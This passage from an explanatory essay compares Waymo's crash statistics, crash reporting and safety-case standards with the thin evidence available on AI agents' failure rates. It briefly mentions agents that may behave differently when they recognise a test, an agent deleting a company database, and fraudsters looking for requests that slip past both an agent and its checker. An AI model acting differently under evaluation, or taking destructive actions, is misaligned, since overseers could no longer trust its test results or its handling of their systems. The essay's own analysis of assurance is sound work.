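Agent developers have the same problem whenever they change the model or edit its prompt, but they can repeat their tests much faster. A thousand copies of an agent can attempt 30 tasks each overnight. By comparison, Waymo was driving almost 15 million miles a month in late 2025, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), and at that pace it would need more than 160 years to drive thirty billion miles.

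The mathematics is right, but the conclusion depends on the target. Researchers need far fewer miles to find out whether a fleet injures fewer people than human drivers do, because injuries are much more common than deaths. RSS also requires data, because its proof covers only the car's planning and engineers still have to measure how often the sensors make dangerous mistakes. Mobileye's researchers expected to do this with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving by combining several sensing systems, which works only if those systems rarely fail together.

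### What 271 million miles have shown

Waymo publishes a running comparison between its driverless cars and human drivers. It takes its own crashes from the reports it must send to NHTSA, and the human ones from police records in the counties where it operates. It then adjusts the human rate to match the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. These are the results for 271.3 million miles up to the end of June 2026:

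| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The most recent peer-reviewed version, by Waymo's own researchers, covers 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* (2025).

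Waymo's cars avoid some kinds of crash much better than others. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes at intersections over the same distance, and Waymo had 15. For rear-end crashes, the figures are 169 and 88.

In most of those 88, the other vehicle probably hit the Waymo. Understanding AI read Waymo's reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) finds the same pattern in federal reports from all operators. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit by another vehicle about eight times as often as they hit one, while for human drivers the two were equally common.

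The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars crashed at a rate 68% lower than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its crash rate was 4% higher than for humans. These figures are based on 64 Waymo crashes in total.

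#### What the comparison leaves out

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so it provides no evidence about the freeway driving that California has since banned. It also counts a crash only if something touched the Waymo. This matches how police records count vehicles, but it misses some harm.

In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV tried to drive around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Nothing touched the Waymo, so the crash would not have counted even if it had happened on a surface street.

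Injury figures are hard to compare because some driverless cars crash with nobody inside to hurt. Jang studied crashes that caused an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, and found that people were hurt in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes and 66% of the human drivers'. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the 28% rose to 44%, which closes about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by about as much as crashes with an injury. This answers the objection well for the overall crash rate, but it doesn't show how badly passengers would have been hurt.

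Waymo also combines the miles from all its software versions. By the strict reasoning of the 2017 paper, each version counts as a different car, so most of those miles were driven by cars no longer in use. The combined record is still evidence about Waymo's process for approving new versions, since that process approved them all, but it is much weaker evidence about any one version.

#### Too few miles to judge deaths

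Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths, so it doesn't report them separately. A rough calculation shows why. American drivers average about one death per 74 million miles. Over Waymo's distance, a fleet with that rate would average 3.7 deaths, and one twice as safe would average 1.8. By chance alone, the first fleet would have two or fewer deaths about 29% of the time, and the safer one would have three or more about 28% of the time. The national rate is also a poor match for city streets.

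A count of deaths would not show who caused them. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, was thrown into the path of another car, and died. Police said that in Dallas in August 2026 a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car*, 2026). Both deaths involved a Waymo, but neither description suggests that the Waymo caused the death.

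The evidence therefore supports a fairly strong claim about injuries on city streets but almost no claim about deaths. A large fall in serious injuries does make a fall in deaths likely, unless the cars have a rare fault that tends to cause fatal crashes.

### Safer than the average driver

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that a lower average rate of harm is necessary but not sufficient. They also doubt that the averages are easy to compare. The average American driver has a 12-year-old car and sometimes drives in snow, at dusk or drunk, while a robotaxi is new and may work mostly in fair weather. The type of road also matters, and in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type as on the safest.

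A new car's other equipment can also hide a bad computer driver. Suppose automatic emergency braking makes a car much safer, and the self-driving software then makes it somewhat more dangerous. The car may still be safer than the average older car, but it would be safer still with a person driving. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy.

An insurance study covering 25 million miles offers partial evidence that Waymo's cars are safe enough. It compared them with human-driven vehicles from the 2018 to 2021 model years, which have more safety equipment than the average car, and Waymo's cars still had 90% fewer injury claims.

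A lower total can also hide a shift of harm from one group to another. Koopman and Widen imagine cars that halve road deaths but kill only children getting on or off school buses. They expect the public would reject those cars despite the lives saved. Waymo's figures show no such shift to pedestrians or cyclists, whose injury crashes fell by 93% and 86%.

Crash rates leave out interference with emergency vehicles, so they may not show how self-driving cars affect emergency crews. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of such interference, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

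The most troubling statistical problem Koopman and Widen raise is that cars with the same software can all fail together after a bad update or an unusual event. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, so their past crash rate is a decent guide to next year's. A fleet, however, could drive hundreds of millions of uneventful miles before many of its cars fail at once. In 2024, Koopman and Widen gave the example of a large power cut that disables traffic signals, and the next year one stranded Waymos across San Francisco. In April 2026, Baidu's robotaxis stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

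Nobody has settled how much safer than people self-driving cars should be. One survey that Koopman and Widen cite found that people might tolerate a car four to five times as safe as a human driver, but that it would have to be a hundred times as safe to be broadly accepted. The human rate of injury crashes is about 5.6 times Waymo's.

### Crash reports and recalls

Most of these comparisons are possible only because the government collects crash reports. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance, which a human driver must supervise at all times. NHTSA issued the order in 2021 and last amended it effective June 2025. According to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, the amendment ended the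 reporting requirement for some Level 2 crashes in which the only serious consequence was that the car needed towing. In *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, NHTSA asks for approval to continue collecting reports for another three years.

The order has a large gap because it requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but other companies don't, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. Tesla also blacks out the description of each crash. The Chinese government publishes no crash data.

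The crash reports need a lot of cleaning before use. Until the 2025 amendment, a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park counted as a reportable crash. IIHS examined 736 crashes and judged that a person would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police. Towing is also a misleading sign of severity, because operators send a tow truck for any car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was, although the automated vehicle was usually the stationary one.

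If the reports reveal a safety defect, the manufacturer has to recall the affected vehicles. Owners of ordinary cars may take months to bring them to a garage, whereas a robotaxi company can update the software in its whole fleet. But every car then runs software without a long track record, and the update may not work. Waymo's update for construction zones, for example, did not solve the problem.

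NHTSA has no standard driving test for self-driving cars yet. An entry in the federal rulemaking agenda describes a plan to identify which driving skills need objective, repeatable tests, along with ways to track safety afterwards.

### Safety cases

A company has to decide whether to release a new version before that version has any record on the road. It can base this decision on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In its safety case, Waymo argues that its cars pose no unreasonable risk. It divides the possible hazards into groups and sets criteria that each release has to meet. Waymo later uses its crash statistics to check whether this process works.

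UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, lists the topics that a safety case has to address. Koopman was its principal author. The standard also requires an independent assessment and calls for the company to keep measuring after release whether its assumptions hold. It doesn't prescribe a particular design or a number of test miles. A company could cover every topic with poor evidence, so a lot depends on how carefully the assessor checks the evidence.

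Safety cases are older than self-driving cars. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured ones, have worked for decades on systems such as aircraft controls. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe the traditional process in eight steps. The table applies them to the refund agent from the earlier section on operating domains:

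| Step | For the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Describe the environment | Customers, fraudsters, the order system and the payment provider |
| State what the system must do | Refund customers who are entitled to it |
| Look for hazards | A customer talks the agent into an undeserved refund, or a report of a fire passes as an ordinary return |
| Set safety requirements | Refunds never exceed $5,000 a day, and a person handles every report of fire or injury |
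| Check that the requirements cover the hazards | Staff read old complaints and look for dangers that neither rule would catch |
| Specify how the system works | The model, prompt, tools, credentials and checker |
| Verify that it meets the requirements | Tests of the spending cap, and many trial conversations |
| Present the assurance case | Somebody with the power to refuse the release reads the argument |

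Engineers put a lot of work into verification, and in aviation they do it very well. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure at that step. Failures come mostly from requirements that missed a hazard. In the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, software pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a faulty reading, a fault the requirements had not dealt with properly. Similarly, in the 2023 Cruise crash, the car pulled over as intended, but its designers had not allowed for a person underneath it. Verifying the refund agent's cap is therefore probably the easy part, and the shop is more likely to go wrong by overlooking a hazard, such as the heater that catches fire.

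#### Where AI assurance might go wrong

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that AI assurance can address the wrong risks, use methods too weak for the risks it does address, or fail to explain its claims to the public. They wrote in response to the safety commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. In their view, those commitments concentrated on malicious users of very powerful future systems and neglected the unintended harm that mediocre AI can do, such as by performing a job badly.

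They also examined company and government safety frameworks and found only weak methods, such as hiring people to attack the model and then adjusting its training. They compare using the model to protect against itself with having a fox guard a henhouse. When engineers can't get strong assurance for one component, they normally add another to compensate, as in the Simplex architecture.

General-purpose models are hard to fit into the eight steps, because nobody can fully specify or verify their behaviour and their developers don't know where people will use them. Bloomfield and Rushby would leave the steps about the environment and its hazards to whoever builds the application, and ask which general claims about the model would help that builder most. For the refund shop, a useful claim might be about how often the model invents an order number when a customer doesn't supply one.

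They give some credit to proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI, which combine a formal specification, a model of the world and a verifier, but say these cover only three of the eight steps. The missing steps include hazard analysis and checking the requirements, which they consider among the hardest and most likely to fail.

#### What a constraint adds to the argument

A safety case is easier to make with runtime constraints because some of its claims no longer depend on the model. The payment provider enforces the $5,000 cap, so the shop can test the cap directly instead of estimating the agent's honesty from thousands of conversations. When the shop installs a new model, it has to repeat the trial conversations but not the test of the cap.

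A checker that sometimes fails can help too. Suppose the shop wants no more than one harmful refund in a million tasks. Showing this directly would take about three million clean runs. The shop could instead test the agent and the checker separately. Showing that the agent attempts a harmful refund at most once in 10,000 tasks takes 30,000 clean runs, and showing that the checker misses at most one harmful refund in 100 takes about 300 harmful examples with no misses. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, the rate of harmful refunds is at most one in a million.

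That condition is hard to meet because the agent and the checker may share blind spots, and a fraudster will look for requests that get past both. The 300 examples should therefore be real attempts that succeeded against the agent, not obvious, made-up cases.

### What agents lack

Developers of AI agents mostly publish benchmark scores, which are a poor substitute for a crash record. If an agent passes all 500 tasks in a benchmark, we can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about once in 167 similar tasks, and real tasks may not be similar. An agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test, a problem that hardly arises with cars.

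A crash rate needs a measure of exposure, meaning how much opportunity there was for something to go wrong. For cars, that measure is miles driven, but it is still easy to compare the wrong rates. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's crashed vehicles per million miles with the 1.9 figure would make the robotaxis look far worse than they are.

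Developers have no agreed unit for measuring an agent's failure rate, and could count tasks, actions, hours or money spent. Suppose an agent destroys a database once in 50,000 tasks and takes 200 actions per task. Measured by action, it fails once in ten million, which sounds much better. If the developer then splits each task among ten agents and counts each agent's share as a task, the failure rate per task falls tenfold, although the risk to the databases is unchanged. Risk also depends on where the agent acts, since a million actions in an empty sandbox are far less risky than a million with access to live customer data.

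Incident rates are hard to estimate even for self-driving cars, one of the few kinds of AI with usable exposure data. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides reported incidents by the miles that companies logged in California and gets 1.67 per million miles. The trends suggest that incidents increased because companies drove more, not because the cars became more dangerous, although neither trend is statistically significant. The rate also includes incidents from several places but only miles driven in California. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that self-driving cars covered about 187 million miles in 2025, but it had to extrapolate from Waymo's announcements and a guess at Waymo's share of all such driving. A researcher could not make even that rough an estimate for coding agents without the companies' private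 logs.

Agents also lack a human baseline. Police have recorded car crashes for decades, and researchers know roughly how many go unreported. Nobody keeps a comparable record of how often employees delete the wrong folder, email a file to the wrong client or pay an invoice twice. Companies usually keep such mistakes to themselves. A shop could measure its staff's error rate on refunds before it brings in an agent, and that would be a better baseline than a national average. But few agents do work that anyone has measured so carefully.

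Reporting duties for AI are newer and narrower than those for cars. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office. Both laws apply to the model's developer and concern severe harm. The public knows about the PocketOS deletion because the company's founder wrote a post. California's law would probably not have required a report, since the deletion hurt nobody and posed no risk of catastrophe.

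No regulator routinely collects reports of agents' mistakes the way NHTSA collects reports of minor collisions, and agents have no widely used equivalent of UL 4600. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification standardises when a checker runs and which verdicts it can return, but not how often the checker may be wrong.

Operators could fairly easily start reporting how many tasks an agent did, what access it had and what failures they found, much as Waymo publishes its miles. The agent's software already logs every action. Finding the failures would be harder, because a wrong figure in a spreadsheet may go unnoticed for a year, while a crash leaves damage that somebody notices. Operators that search hardest for mistakes would report the most failures, so a regulator comparing the totals would have to check how thoroughly each operator had searched.
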